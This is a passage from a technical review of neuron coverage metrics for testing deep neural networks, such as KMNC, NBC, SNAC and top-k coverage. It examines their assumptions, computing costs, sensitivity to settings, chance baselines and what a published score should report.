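Yuan and colleagues concluded that a metric should not cut outputs into sections. Their alternative, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the outputs in a layer spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, agreed that sections and thresholds lose information but defended them because a section stays covered once a test has covered it, so the score never falls as a suite grows.

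A measure of spread can fall when tests are added. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even if the new tests are useful. Yuan and colleagues avoid such drops by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if they come last.

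Kim and colleagues also want a coverage score to have a known maximum, so that testers can tell when to stop. KMNC has a known maximum in principle, if every neuron's range has nonzero width and inputs exist for all its sections. NBC's nominal maximum is 100%, but the real maximum is lower in a network with many ReLU neurons, and testers have to work it out from the profile.

### Is leaving the range worth testing?

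NBC and SNAC are based on the assumption that it is worth looking for faults where neuron outputs fall outside the range seen in profiling. The argument is that no training examples produced such outputs, so training has not corrected the network's behaviour there. For SNAC, Ma and colleagues add that interpretability research had linked unusually active neurons to learned patterns. This is a reason to pay attention to high outputs in general, but it does not show that the highest profiled output is the right threshold.

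NBC and SNAC both miss rare outputs inside the profiled range. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons whose outputs form dense clusters with empty space between them. A new input whose outputs fall in that space is unlike anything in the training data, but neither metric increases because each neuron stays between its lowest and highest profiled values.

Conversely, an output can leave the range without any new behaviour. Suppose the example network uses only ReLU and adds no constants to its sums. Multiplying every number in an input by five then multiplies every neuron's output by five. For x2, the outputs become 30, 0, 12.5, 15 and 5. Four of the five neurons now exceed their ranges, so SNAC is 4/5, although the output neurons keep the same order and the network chooses the same label.

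The effect is usually weaker in practice, because real images have a maximum brightness and most networks add constants. Even so, SNAC can respond to the strength of an input rather than its content. In a network that adds no constants, a darker copy of a training image could never raise SNAC, even though darkening a road image made one of the steering networks steer into the guardrail.

Experiments are needed to determine whether out-of-range outputs coincide with faults more often than other outputs do. Ma and colleagues investigated this by adding adversarial examples to the test sets. This raised the coverage scores, but adding any new inputs can also raise them.

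### Memory and computing time

Profiling requires running the network once on every training input. For ImageNet, this would take about 280 times as many runs as testing on the 5,000 test images. A tester has to profile each network only once, but must repeat this after any retraining because new weights produce new ranges.

KMNC's memory use depends mainly on k. Ren and colleagues count one stored entry per neuron for NC, three for NBC and SNAC, and k + 2 for KMNC (the two bounds and a mark for each section). For ResNet50's 94,059 neurons, NBC needs about 282,000 entries, while KMNC with k = 10,000 needs about 941 million. If each position in a channel counted as a separate neuron, KMNC would need about 150 billion entries for VGG-19.

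Ren and colleagues also estimate that the time to compute KMNC grows in proportion to k, which is true if a program checks every section in turn. A program can instead find the right section in one step by dividing the output's distance from the minimum by the width of a section. Yuan and colleagues found that tests guided by existing coverage code spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage. Most of this code handled neurons one at a time in loops, and rewriting it as operations on whole tables of numbers made it more than 100 times faster.

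Ordering tests by these metrics takes much longer than computing a single score. Feng and colleagues repeatedly selected the test that would add the most coverage, reassessing all the remaining tests after each choice. For 10,000 MNIST images on LeNet-5, this took nine seconds with NBC or SNAC. With KMNC it took nearly nine and a half hours at k = 1,000, and at k = 10,000 it had not finished after 12 hours.

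Most of the gap comes from the number of images needed to reach the highest coverage that the whole set could achieve. The program could stop looking for new coverage after selecting 38 images for NBC and 35 for SNAC, but it had to select 8,814 for KMNC at k = 1,000.

### Poor or missing training data

A single input can set the lowest or highest output in the training data, so one bad image can distort a neuron's range. If a corrupted image gave a1 an output of 100 during profiling, a1's range would run from 0 to 100, with sections from 0 to 50 and 50 to 100. The outputs 4, 6 and 12 would all fall in the lower section. KMNC would drop from 8/10 to 7/10, and SNAC and NBC would drop to zero, although neither the tests nor the network had changed. Ma and colleagues list training data quality as a threat to their results, and chose well-known networks with good data for that reason. They also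 tried moving the bounds outwards, but this cannot correct a range that is already too wide.

Profiling too few inputs has the opposite effect. If a tester profiled 10,000 MNIST images instead of 60,000, the chance that a neuron's highest output came from one of the 10,000 test images would rise from 14.3% to 50%. SNAC would more than triple only because the ranges were narrower. Two teams that profile different amounts of data cannot compare their scores, even with the same network and tests.

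Many developers release a network without its training data. A tester can then estimate each neuron's output range from other inputs, and some descriptions of the method allow for this. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) treats the bounds as estimates that typically come from the training data, and *Fuzzing the brain* mentions only running the model on a set of input data. But the reason for using the range was that the training inputs had shaped the network's weights, and this reason is weaker when the range comes from other data.

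Large language models raise this difficulty even when some training data are available. Ren and colleagues took models already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on specific tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They list only the training sets for these tasks. A range computed from a set of film reviews, for example, describes a neuron's behavior on such reviews, and an output outside that range may be normal for the text the model first learned from.

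## How does top-k coverage rank the neurons of a layer?

DeepGauge's top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) needs no training data, so a tester can compute it for a network whose developers never released any. It compares the neurons of one layer with each other on one input, and covers the k neurons with the highest outputs. TKNC is the share of neurons that reach the top k of their layer on at least one test:

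```
top(x, i, k) = the k neurons of layer i with the highest outputs on x

TKNC(T, k) = |{ n ∈ N : n ∈ top(x, i, k) for at least one x ∈ T }| / |N|
             (i is the layer that contains n)
```

In the example network, a1 has the highest output in layer A on all three tests, and b1 has the highest in layer B. TKNC is therefore 2/5 for k = 1. With k = 2, a3 and b2 also count, and TKNC is 4/5. Test x1 alone gives the same two scores.

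A neuron can be in the top k without being active. On x1, b2 outputs 0 but still ranks second in its layer of two neurons. With k = 3, TKNC rises to 5/5 because a2 also counts, even though it outputs 0 on every test.

The tester has to choose only k. *Neuron Coverage*, the documentation for the network-testing library dnn-tip, lists it as a tunable setting. Ma and colleagues tried k = 1, 2 and 3. Raising k can never lower the score, because the top two neurons always include the top one. Yuan and colleagues object that a suitable k depends on the network's structure, and that earlier papers give testers little help in choosing such settings.

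Ranking makes TKNC insensitive to how strongly an input activates the layer overall. Multiplying every output on x2 by five raised SNAC to 4/5, but it doesn't change the order of the neurons, so TKNC stays the same. The drawback is that the size of an output no longer matters once the neurons are ranked. Neuron a1 outputs 4, 6 and 12 on the three tests and counts the same way each time.

### The effect of layer width

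One test covers k neurons in every layer that has at least k, and the whole of any narrower layer. As Feng and colleagues point out, every single test therefore has the same TKNC, so the metric can compare suites but cannot rank individual tests. What one test scores depends on the network:

| Network | Layers | Neurons | One test, k = 1 | One test, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 5 | 42 | 11.9% | 35.7% |
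| LeNet-5 | 7 | 258 | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| VGG-19 | 24 | 16,168 | 0.15% | 0.45% |

At k = 3, a single image covers 35.7% of LeNet-1's neurons because the network's layers are narrow. The first layer, for example, has four channels, and any image covers three of them. A test suite for VGG-19 needs at least 81 images to reach the same percentage, even if no two images share a top neuron. (The LeNet totals come from Feng and colleagues.)

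A layer of w neurons needs at least w/k tests for full coverage. The example network in MindSpore's code has layers of 6, 16, 120, 84 and 10 neurons. At k = 3, two tests could cover the first layer, but the third needs at least 40.

With k = 1, top-k coverage of a classifier's last layer only measures which classes the network has predicted. Sun and colleagues define the predicted label as the output neuron with the highest value, so a test suite covers the whole layer once the network has predicted every class, correctly or not. If a steering network has a single output neuron, the first test covers its last layer. Sun and colleagues avoid both effects by counting only hidden neurons.

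These output neurons can account for much of the coverage in a small network. Ma and colleagues count 52 neurons in LeNet-1, ten more than Feng and colleagues, and their count for LeNet-5 is also ten higher. They probably counted the ten outputs twice, before and after the step that converts scores to probabilities. That step preserves the order of the scores, so the same neuron has the highest score both times. If so, a suite on which LeNet-1 predicts every digit at least once would cover 20 of the 52 neurons through the outputs alone. The full MNIST test set covered 32 neurons at k = 1, so it would have covered only 12 of the network's 32 hidden neurons.

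Coverage also stops rising early. When Feng and colleagues ordered the 10,000 MNIST test images by added coverage on LeNet-5, the first 86 images reached the same TKNC as the whole set for k = 1, the first 67 for k = 2 and the first 57 for k = 3. Ties aside, each image has one top neuron per layer, so 86 images can cover at most 86 neurons in a layer for k = 1. If their LeNet-5 has the usual layer of 120 neurons, at least 34 of those neurons never ranked first on any of the 10,000 images.

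### Ties and channels

DeepGauge's definition doesn't specify what happens when several neurons share the k-th highest output. Feng and colleagues count every neuron whose output is at least as high as the k-th highest, and MindSpore's code does the same. In a ReLU layer, where many outputs are exactly zero, this rule can let one test cover the whole layer. If only two of 120 neurons have a positive output and k = 3, the third-highest output is 0, so all 120 neurons count. An input that barely activates a layer can thus cover more of it than an ordinary one, and single tests no longer all have the same score.

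A program could instead sort the neurons and keep exactly k, but it would then have to choose arbitrarily among those tied at zero, for instance by their position in the list. At k = 1, Feng and colleagues report 66% coverage for LeNet-5 on the MNIST test set, while Ma and colleagues report 49.3%. Different rules for breaking ties could explain part of that gap, although the two teams may also have trained their networks differently.

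MindSpore's code looks up the k-th highest output directly, so it stops with an error if a layer has fewer than k neurons. With its default of k = 3, a tester would have to leave out the last layer of a steering network.

For convolutional layers, the code ranks channels by their average activation, so a channel that responds weakly across the whole image can rank above one that responds strongly at a few positions.

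In the 56-layer ResNet that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested, one input at k = 1 covers 56 neurons. That is 2.7% of the network's 2,042 channels, but it would be only 0.01% if each of the network's 532,490 positions counted as a neuron.

### Patterns of top neurons

TKNC records that a neuron has been in the top k, but not which others were there with it. DeepGauge's companion measure, top-k neuron patterns (TKNP), counts the combinations. The pattern of an input is the list of its top-k sets, one for each layer:

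```
pattern(x, k) = (top(x, 1, k), top(x, 2, k), ..., top(x, L, k))
                (L is the number of layers)

TKNP(T, k) = number of different patterns among the tests in T
```

In the example, all three tests have the pattern ({a1}, {b1}) at k = 1, so TKNP is 1. It is also 1 at k = 2, where the only pattern is ({a1, a3}, {b1, b2}). If a3 ranked first in layer A and b1 ranked first in layer B on a fourth test, TKNP at k = 1 would rise to 2.

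Top-k neuron patterns could in principle detect the combination of red and a nose in DeepXplore's red-nosed face, which the other metrics miss. A red car might put the neuron for red in the top two, and an ordinary face might put the neuron for noses there, but only the red-nosed face would put both there at once.

TKNP is a count. Dividing it by the number of possible patterns would be of little use, because a realistic test suite could produce only a tiny fraction of them. For a network with layers of 6, 16, 120, 84 and 10 neurons, there are about 9.7 million possible patterns at k = 1 and 36 quadrillion at k = 3.

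Ma and colleagues counted the patterns for the ordinary test images:

| Network | Images | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 10,000 | 76 | 915 | 3,716 |
| LeNet-4 | 10,000 | 787 | 6,190 | 9,301 |
| LeNet-5 | 10,000 | 1,136 | 6,947 | 9,684 |
| VGG-19 | 5,000 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |
| ResNet50 | 5,000 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

On the two large networks, almost every image has its own pattern, so TKNP is little more than a count of the images. The one missing pattern may only reflect a duplicate image in the sample. When Ma and colleagues added 5,000 adversarial examples, the count on ResNet50 doubled from 4,999 to 9,998 for two of the three attacks.

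If a criterion puts every input in its own group, any new image raises the score, whether or not it tests anything new, so the score gives a tester no guidance. Ma and colleagues write that a tester who selects k properly for the network can mostly tell inputs apart by their patterns. But on VGG-19 and ResNet50, the pattern count already reaches its limit at k = 1, the smallest possible value.

Yuan and colleagues object that inputs from one or a few classes easily saturate both TKNC and TKNP, so neither is a good measure of a test suite's diversity. They illustrate this with a layer of two neurons, which allows only two patterns at k = 1. VGG-19 allows an almost unlimited number of patterns, but TKNP has a similar weakness there, because 5,000 photographs of dogs would probably also score close to 5,000.

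Ma and colleagues also found that adversarial examples produce many new patterns, and concluded that tests with new patterns have a better chance of finding defects. At k = 1, part of this result follows from the definition. If the pattern includes the output layer, as their neuron totals suggest, it contains the predicted label. An attack that changes the label therefore always changes the image's pattern, whatever happens in the hidden layers. Even so, one attack on VGG-19 raised the count at k = 1 only from 4,999 to 8,265, so more than 1,700 of the altered images added no pattern. These images either kept their original labels or shared patterns with other images.

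TKNP also takes more memory as the test suite grows, because a program has to store every pattern it has seen, while TKNC requires only one mark per neuron.

### Do the most active neurons matter most?

Both measures assume that the outputs of different neurons in a layer are comparable. The argument against a common threshold also counts against ranking raw outputs. If neurons p (5 to 5.2) and q (0 to 0.1) from that argument were in the same layer, p would rank above q on every input, even with q at the top of its range and p at the bottom. Doubling a ReLU neuron's output and halving the weights that the next layer applies to it can also change the order without changing the network's answers.

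DeepGauge reports that the top neurons often come from a fixed subset of each layer, and suggests that this subset might describe the skeleton of the network's main function. But neuron p would belong to such a subset simply because its outputs are large, whether or not the network relies on it.

The other assumption is that the most active neurons are responsible for a layer's function. Ma and colleagues support it with the same interpretability research they cite for SNAC, two papers from 2018, one on concept activation vectors and one on the effect of removing individual units. Neither method ranks neurons by output. A concept activation vector represents a concept as a direction in the activations of a whole layer, and removing a unit measures how much the network depends on it, which can differ from how active it is.

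A neuron affects the next layer through its output multiplied by a weight, so the neuron with the highest output may not have the largest effect. On x3, a1 outputs 12 and a3 outputs 3. If the weight from a1 to b1 is 0.01 and the weight from a3 to b1 is 1, a1 adds 0.12 to b1's sum and a3 adds 3. At k = 1, TKNC still counts only a1, because it ranks neurons by output alone.

Low outputs can matter too. Suppose a neuron usually outputs 5 and has a weight of −1 on the score for "car". If it outputs 0 instead, that score rises by 5, which may be enough to change the answer. Yuan and colleagues note that a neuron below the activation threshold can still affect the prediction. Ma and colleagues write on DeepGauge's companion website that inactive neurons play an important role in the final decision. Their paper leaves criteria that combine highly active and barely active neurons to future work.

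Their experiments give the assumption little support. On LeNet-1 at k = 1, three of the four attacks each added 10,000 adversarial images without bringing any new neuron to the top of its layer, so the suite's TKNC score did not change. According to the website, this suggests that the set of dominant neurons is stable.

Some later criteria select neurons by their contribution to the network's decision. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepImportance and Neuron Path Coverage (NPC) both use layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's answer back through its layers to find the neurons responsible for it. Selecting neurons this way comes closer to what TKNC is meant to capture, but it requires more access to the network. Yuan and colleagues note that NPC needs the weights and gradients (how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each neuron), while TKNC needs only the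 neurons' outputs.

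## How much do thresholds, section counts and suite size change the scores?

The same tests on the same network can get very different coverage scores, because each metric has settings that the tester chooses. On LeNet-5, Pei and colleagues found that a single MNIST image activates about 84 of the 268 neurons (31%), apparently at the default threshold of 0. In their comparison with line coverage, they used a threshold of 0.75, and ten random images covered only 25.7% of the neurons.

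### The activation threshold

Pei and colleagues set the neuron coverage (NC) threshold t to 0 when they generated tests on which similar networks disagree, to 0.25 when they measured how varied such tests were, and to 0.75 when they compared NC with line coverage. In another experiment they varied t and compared DeepXplore's tests with adversarial examples and random picks from the test set. Each of the three sets was 1% the size of the original test set, and all three covered fewer neurons as t rose.

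For a fixed suite and network, no other result is possible except a tie. An output above a high threshold is also above every lower one, so raising t can never raise NC. How fast the score falls depends on one number per neuron, its highest output on any test:

```
NC(T, t) = share of neurons whose highest output on T is above t
```

In the example network, the highest outputs without layer scaling are 12 for a1, 0 for a2, 3 for a3, 3 for b1 and 1 for b2. This gives:

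| t | Neurons above t | NC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a1, a3, b1, b2 | 4/5 |
| 1 | a1, a3, b1 | 3/5 |
| 3 | a1 | 1/5 |
| 12 | none | 0/5 |

A tester who saves these five numbers can compute NC at any threshold without running the tests again.

At t = 0, coverage also depends on whether an output equal to the threshold counts as activation. *Fuzzing the brain* defines a neuron as activated if its output is greater than or equal to t. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than 0, so any single test gives a ReLU network 100% coverage at t = 0. Layer scaling doesn't prevent this, because scaled outputs are never negative either.

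### Scaled neuron coverage and top-k coverage

With layer scaling, NC at a high threshold turns into top-k neuron coverage (TKNC). Suppose that each neuron has a single output, as in a fully connected layer. On every test, scaling sets the highest output in each layer to exactly 1 and all lower outputs to less than 1. If t is just below 1, only the top neuron of each layer passes, which is also the neuron that TKNC counts at k = 1:

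```
NC(T, t) = TKNC(T, 1)    for s ≤ t < 1

s = the highest scaled output below 1, over all layers and tests
```

In the example network, s is a3's scaled output on x2, or about 0.42. For thresholds from s up to 1, NC is 2/5, the same as TKNC at k = 1. At lower thresholds the top neurons are still covered and others may be too, so scaled NC is never below TKNC at k = 1. The two metrics therefore partly measure the same thing, so a suite that scores well on both has not passed two independent checks.

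If two neurons share the highest output, both scale to 1 and NC counts both. TKNC gives the same result if it counts every tied neuron, but not if the implementation keeps exactly k neurons. The two metrics also differ on a steering network's single output neuron, which TKNC always counts as covered and the DeepTest code never does.

The link between NC and TKNC does not hold for convolutional channels if the program averages each channel's scaled values over all positions. A channel's average reaches 1 only if every position has the layer's highest value. NC may therefore cover no channel in the layer at a threshold near 1, while TKNC still covers one.

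Published scores on the full MNIST test set fit this account. At t = 0.75, Pei and colleagues report NC of 76.4% for LeNet-4 and 83.6% for LeNet-5. Both are higher than the TKNC scores Ma and colleagues report for k = 1 (62.2% and 49.3%). For LeNet-1, NC is slightly lower than TKNC (57.7% against 61.5%). The hidden neurons of a standard LeNet-1 are all convolutional or pooling channels, so averaging could explain the reversal.

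### How few inputs reach full neuron coverage?

Several papers criticise NC because a handful of inputs can bring it close to 100%. Sun and colleagues write that a few training inputs were enough in their experiments. They count a neuron as covered if the sum it passes to ReLU is not negative, which is close to NC at t = 0 without layer scaling. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports 100% on LeNet-1 with two test inputs, because most inputs activate every neuron.

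The same paper cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes what seems to be the same experiment. The researchers picked 25 MNIST images at random, but they gave each inactive neuron a random value between 0 and 0.1. If these were hidden neurons, the researchers set the values that NC is supposed to measure. They may instead have been input pixels, which Sun and colleagues also call neurons, in which case the researchers added faint noise to the black background. Either way, the result does not show what 25 unaltered images would cover.

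Feng and colleagues report the most extreme case, in which one MNIST image covers 100% of LeNet-5 at t = 0. This conflicts with the 31% that Pei and colleagues report, probably because their implementations differ. If outputs are scaled within each layer and a neuron must exceed the threshold to count as activated, one image cannot cover a whole fully connected layer, because scaling always sets the lowest output to 0. Without scaling, every neuron would need a positive output, which is very unlikely in a ReLU network of this size. Feng and colleagues may have used an activation function whose outputs are always positive, or their code may count an output of 0 as activated. In either case, any image would score 100%.

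When Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers of the image and driving networks, they also reached 100% coverage from few starting inputs: nine digits, 12 road images, 35 photographs, six PDF files or 16 Android apps. But DeepXplore alters its starting inputs and can use each one repeatedly, so the finished suites may have contained more tests than starting inputs.

Even when coverage requires many inputs, those inputs don't have to be varied. Yuan and colleagues give an example with two neurons, where images of the digit 1 alone bring neuron coverage (NC) to its maximum.

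The criticism is strongest for t = 0 without layer scaling. Pei and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both found that at t = 0.75, all 10,000 MNIST test images still left about 16% of LeNet-5's neurons uncovered.

### The settings of DeepGauge's metrics

Ma and colleagues computed each of their metrics with two or three settings. For neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC), they moved the bounds outwards by half a standard deviation or a whole one. The standard deviation (σ) measures how much a neuron's outputs varied in profiling. The table gives the scores in per cent for the ordinary test images, 10,000 for the LeNet networks and 5,000 for the other two:

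| Metric | Setting | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | VGG-19 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC | k = 1,000 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| KMNC | k = 10,000 | 37.3 | 39.7 | 37.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| NBC | original bounds | 43.3 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| NBC | moved by 0.5σ | 17.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| NBC | moved by σ | 8.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| SNAC | original bound | 38.5 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
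| SNAC | raised by 0.5σ | 23.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| SNAC | raised by σ | 17.3 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| TKNC | k = 1 | 61.5 | 62.2 | 49.3 | 58.8 | 26.8 |
| TKNC | k = 2 | 86.5 | 79.1 | 63.8 | 74.3 | 36.0 |
| TKNC | k = 3 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 72.4 | 81.6 | 42.3 |

When the bound rises by half a standard deviation, the number of LeNet-4 neurons that SNAC counts as covered falls from 20 to two, and a whole standard deviation leaves only one. So 18 of the 20 neurons exceeded their training range by at most half a standard deviation. Comparing the three bounds gives a rough idea of how far outside the range the outputs lie, which the rest of the table cannot show.

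The settings can also change which network has the higher score. SNAC is almost three times as high for LeNet-4 as for VGG-19 with the original bound, but less than half as high when the bound is raised by half a standard deviation. TKNC is slightly higher for LeNet-4 than for LeNet-1 at k = 1, but clearly lower at k = 2.

Increasing the number of KMNC sections from 1,000 to 10,000 splits each section into ten. The score cannot rise, because an empty section only splits into empty parts. It also cannot fall below a tenth of its old value, because a section that contains an output has at least one part that contains it. LeNet-4 scored 70.4% with 1,000 sections, so its score with 10,000 could have been anywhere from 7.04% to 70.4%.

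Increasing the number of sections, k, can raise a neuron's coverage on the same tests unless each new section fits inside an old one. Suppose a neuron's output ranges from 0 to 10 and two tests give outputs of 1 and 4. With k = 2, both outputs fall in the lower half, so coverage is 50%. With k = 3, the first boundary is at 3.33, so the outputs fall in two of the three sections and coverage rises to 67%.

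Sun and colleagues call one metric weaker than another if every suite that scores 100% on the second also scores 100% on the first. KMNC is weaker with 1,000 sections than with 10,000, and NC is weaker at t = 0 than at t = 0.75. TKNC is weaker at k = 3 than at k = 1, and SNAC becomes stronger as the bound rises. But this ordering doesn't measure how much two scores differ below 100%, where nearly all published scores lie.

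Two teams can get different scores even with identical settings. Feng and colleagues and Ma and colleagues report similar SNAC scores for LeNet-5 with the original bound. With the bound raised by one standard deviation, Feng and colleagues report 0.78%, or about two neurons, and Ma and colleagues report 2.2%, or about six.

### Adding tests

Adding a test can never lower NC, any of the DeepGauge percentages or the count of top-k patterns, as long as the network, settings and profile do not change. Each metric counts the neurons, sections, regions or patterns that at least one test covers. A new test can add to that count but cannot remove anything from it, and any total the count is divided by stays the same. Accuracy, by contrast, falls whenever the network gets a new test wrong.

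A test suite always scores at least as high as any suite it contains, so a large suite has an advantage over a small one even if its extra tests are ordinary. When Pei and colleagues varied the threshold, they avoided this problem by using the same number of inputs from each source.

How much a larger suite gains depends heavily on the metric. When Feng and colleagues ordered the MNIST test images by added coverage on LeNet-5, the number needed to match the score of all 10,000 ranged from one to 8,814:

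| Metric | Setting | Score of all 10,000 images | Images needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | t = 0 | 100% | 1 |
| NC | t = 0.75 | 84% | 22 |
| SNAC | original bound | 14% | 35 |
| SNAC | raised by 0.5σ | 2% | 5 |
| SNAC | raised by σ | 0.78% | 3 |
| TKNC | k = 1 | 66% | 86 |
| TKNC | k = 3 | 76% | 57 |
| KMNC | k = 1,000 | 63% | 8,814 |

At t = 0.75, the other 9,978 images add nothing to NC once these 22 are in the suite. Even fewer might be enough, because picking the best next image each time does not always produce the smallest possible set. A random selection would need more images to reach the same score.

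The number of tests can limit the KMNC score. A single test scores at most 1/k, so n tests score at most n/k. With 5,000 images and k = 10,000, the maximum is 50%, which makes VGG-19's score of 13.5% and ResNet50's 22.8% look less low.

### What KMNC would evenly spread outputs give?

To reach the ceiling, every test would have to land in a new section for every neuron. A random sample can't be expected to do this, even if a neuron's outputs are spread evenly over its range, because some outputs will fall in the same section by chance. One output misses a given section with probability 1 − 1/k, and n independent outputs all miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)^n. The expected score is therefore

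```
expected KMNC = 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n
```

An even spread is the best case for a random sample. If outputs favour some sections, repeated hits on those add nothing, while the others are more likely to stay empty. The table compares this calculation with the scores that Ma and colleagues measured:

| Network | Tests | k | Ceiling | Even spread | Measured | Measured as share of even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
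| LeNet-4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 70.4% | 70% |
| LeNet-4 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 63.2% | 39.7% | 63% |
| VGG-19 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 99.3% | 32.2% | 32% |
| VGG-19 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 39.3% | 13.5% | 34% |
| ResNet50 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 99.3% | 43.0% | 43% |
| ResNet50 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 39.3% | 22.8% | 58% |

When the section count k rises from 1,000 to 10,000, VGG-19's measured score drops by more than half, but its share of the even-spread score hardly changes. For ResNet50, the share rises. This can happen when outputs cluster in a small part of the range. If sections are wide, the ones in that part are soon covered and further outputs there add no coverage, while narrower sections leave more room for new coverage.

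The gap between the measured and even-spread scores shows that the outputs are far from even, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' plot of a ResNet50 neuron whose outputs are mostly near zero. Inactive ReLU neurons explain some of the gap. If a neuron outputs 0 on half of 10,000 images and spreads its other 5,000 outputs evenly, its expected KMNC at k = 10,000 is about 39%, close to LeNet-4's score. But at k = 1,000 the same assumption gives over 99%, while the measured score is 70.4%, so the non-zero outputs must be uneven too.

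Full KMNC takes far more tests than the minimum of k. If a neuron's outputs are evenly spread across its k sections, reaching every section takes about k × (ln k + 0.58) random tests on average. That is roughly 7,500 tests for k = 1,000. For k = 10,000 it is roughly 98,000, which is more than the 70,000 images in MNIST. A tester who sets k to 10,000 and finds low coverage on a set of this size has learned little about the images.

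A similar calculation applies to TKNC. VGG-19 has two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each. If every neuron in a layer were equally likely to rank first, about 70% of the neurons in these two layers would do so for at least one of 5,000 images. Nearly all neurons in the narrower layers would too, so the whole network would score about 85% at k = 1. The measured score of 58.8% is well below that, but about 15 of the 41 percentage points between it and 100% would be missing even with equal chances.

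### Chance and the training range

For SNAC, ordinary test inputs raise the score simply because there are more of them. The argument that gave 14.3% for the MNIST test set works for a suite of any size. If m tests and n profiled inputs come from the same source, and there are no ties, the expected SNAC is

```
expected SNAC = m / (m + n)
```

This baseline is a calculation and does not come from DeepGauge. With the 60,000 MNIST training images as the profile, it gives:

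| Ordinary tests | Expected SNAC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 25% |
| 60,000 | 50% |

A suite of 20,000 images, the size Ma and colleagues used after adding adversarial examples, should therefore score 25% even if all its images were ordinary.

LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 score close to the baseline on the 10,000 test images. For LeNet-1, the baseline predicts that seven of the 52 neurons will go above their range, but 20 do.

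LeNet-1's score is harder to explain. Its neurons do not leave their ranges independently, since a pooling channel repeats values from the convolutional channel before it and one unusual image can push several neurons out of range at once. In a network of 52 neurons, this makes the score vary widely. But nine of the 20 neurons exceeded the bound by more than one standard deviation, compared with one in LeNet-4 and six in LeNet-5. This suggests a real mismatch between LeNet-1's profile and its outputs on the test images.

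One possible cause is that the profile covered fewer images. The baseline would match 38.5% if the profile had used about 16,000 images, but Ma and colleagues say they used 60,000 for all three LeNet networks. Another is that the test images differ from the training images in a way that affects LeNet-1 but has little effect on LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, which show no such excess on the same images. The published scores are not enough to determine the cause.

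NBC has a chance baseline too, but it depends on how many neurons can go below their lowest profiled output. The expected NBC for the MNIST test set is also 14.3% if all of them can, and half that, 7.1%, if none can because every neuron's minimum is fixed at zero. LeNet-4 (9.1%) and LeNet-5 (8.6%) lie between the two, while LeNet-1 (43.3%) is again far above chance.

Moving the bounds outwards removes many of these chance results, because an ordinary test image that sets a new maximum often does so by a small margin. The share that remains depends on the shape of each neuron's output distribution. A tester can estimate this share by profiling only part of the training data and measuring SNAC on the rest.

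### What to report with a score

A coverage percentage is only comparable with another if both come from the same network, or at least from the same way of choosing layers and counting neurons. The total number of neurons often reveals whether a program counted channels or positions. The settings to report differ by metric:

| Metric | Settings to report |
|---|---|
| NC | t; whether an output equal to t counts; whether the program scales layers |
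| KMNC | k; the profiling data; how the program treats neurons whose range has zero width |
| NBC, SNAC | the profiling data and the number of inputs in it; how far the bounds were moved |
| TKNC | k; how the program handles ties |

For convolutional layers, all of these also require the rule that turns a channel into a single number. Notation alone can mislead because the number in parentheses has a different meaning for each metric. Feng and colleagues write SNAC(1) for a bound raised by one standard deviation and TKNC(1) for the single top neuron of each layer.

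Researchers can often publish one number per neuron that lets readers compute a score at any setting. For NC, this number is the neuron's highest output, and for TKNC it is the neuron's best rank on any test. In the example network, the best ranks are 1 for a1, 3 for a2, 2 for a3, 1 for b1 and 2 for b2, so TKNC is 2/5 at k = 1, 4/5 at k = 2 and 5/5 at k = 3. For SNAC, the number is the distance between the neuron's highest test output and its upper bound, measured in standard deviations. KMNC needs more data because the section boundaries change with k.

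A coverage report should include the number of tests, how the tester chose them, and the score of a random suite of the same size. A percentage also does not show how often the tests covered each neuron. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* argues that activating a neuron once or a few times may not be enough to bring out its different behaviours. The tool it presents, DNNCov, therefore also reports the lowest, highest and average number of tests that cover each item, and how much that number varies.

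For small networks, the number of covered neurons is more informative than the percentage. A full entry for LeNet-4 would list its SNAC as 20 of 148 neurons (13.5%) on the 10,000 MNIST test images. It would also note that the bounds were taken unchanged from the 60,000 training images and that the chance baseline is 21 neurons (14.3%).

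## Is a neuron a unit of program logic?

All the metrics in the neuron coverage family count what happens at individual neurons. These counts measure how much of a network's logic the tests exercise only if each neuron holds a separate part of that logic, as each statement does in a program. Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron does, because it tends to extract a specific feature of the input independently of the others and so learns different rules from them. If they are right, a test that activates a neuron exercises a rule that the network learned in training, and neuron coverage (NC) estimates how many of these rules the tests have exercised.

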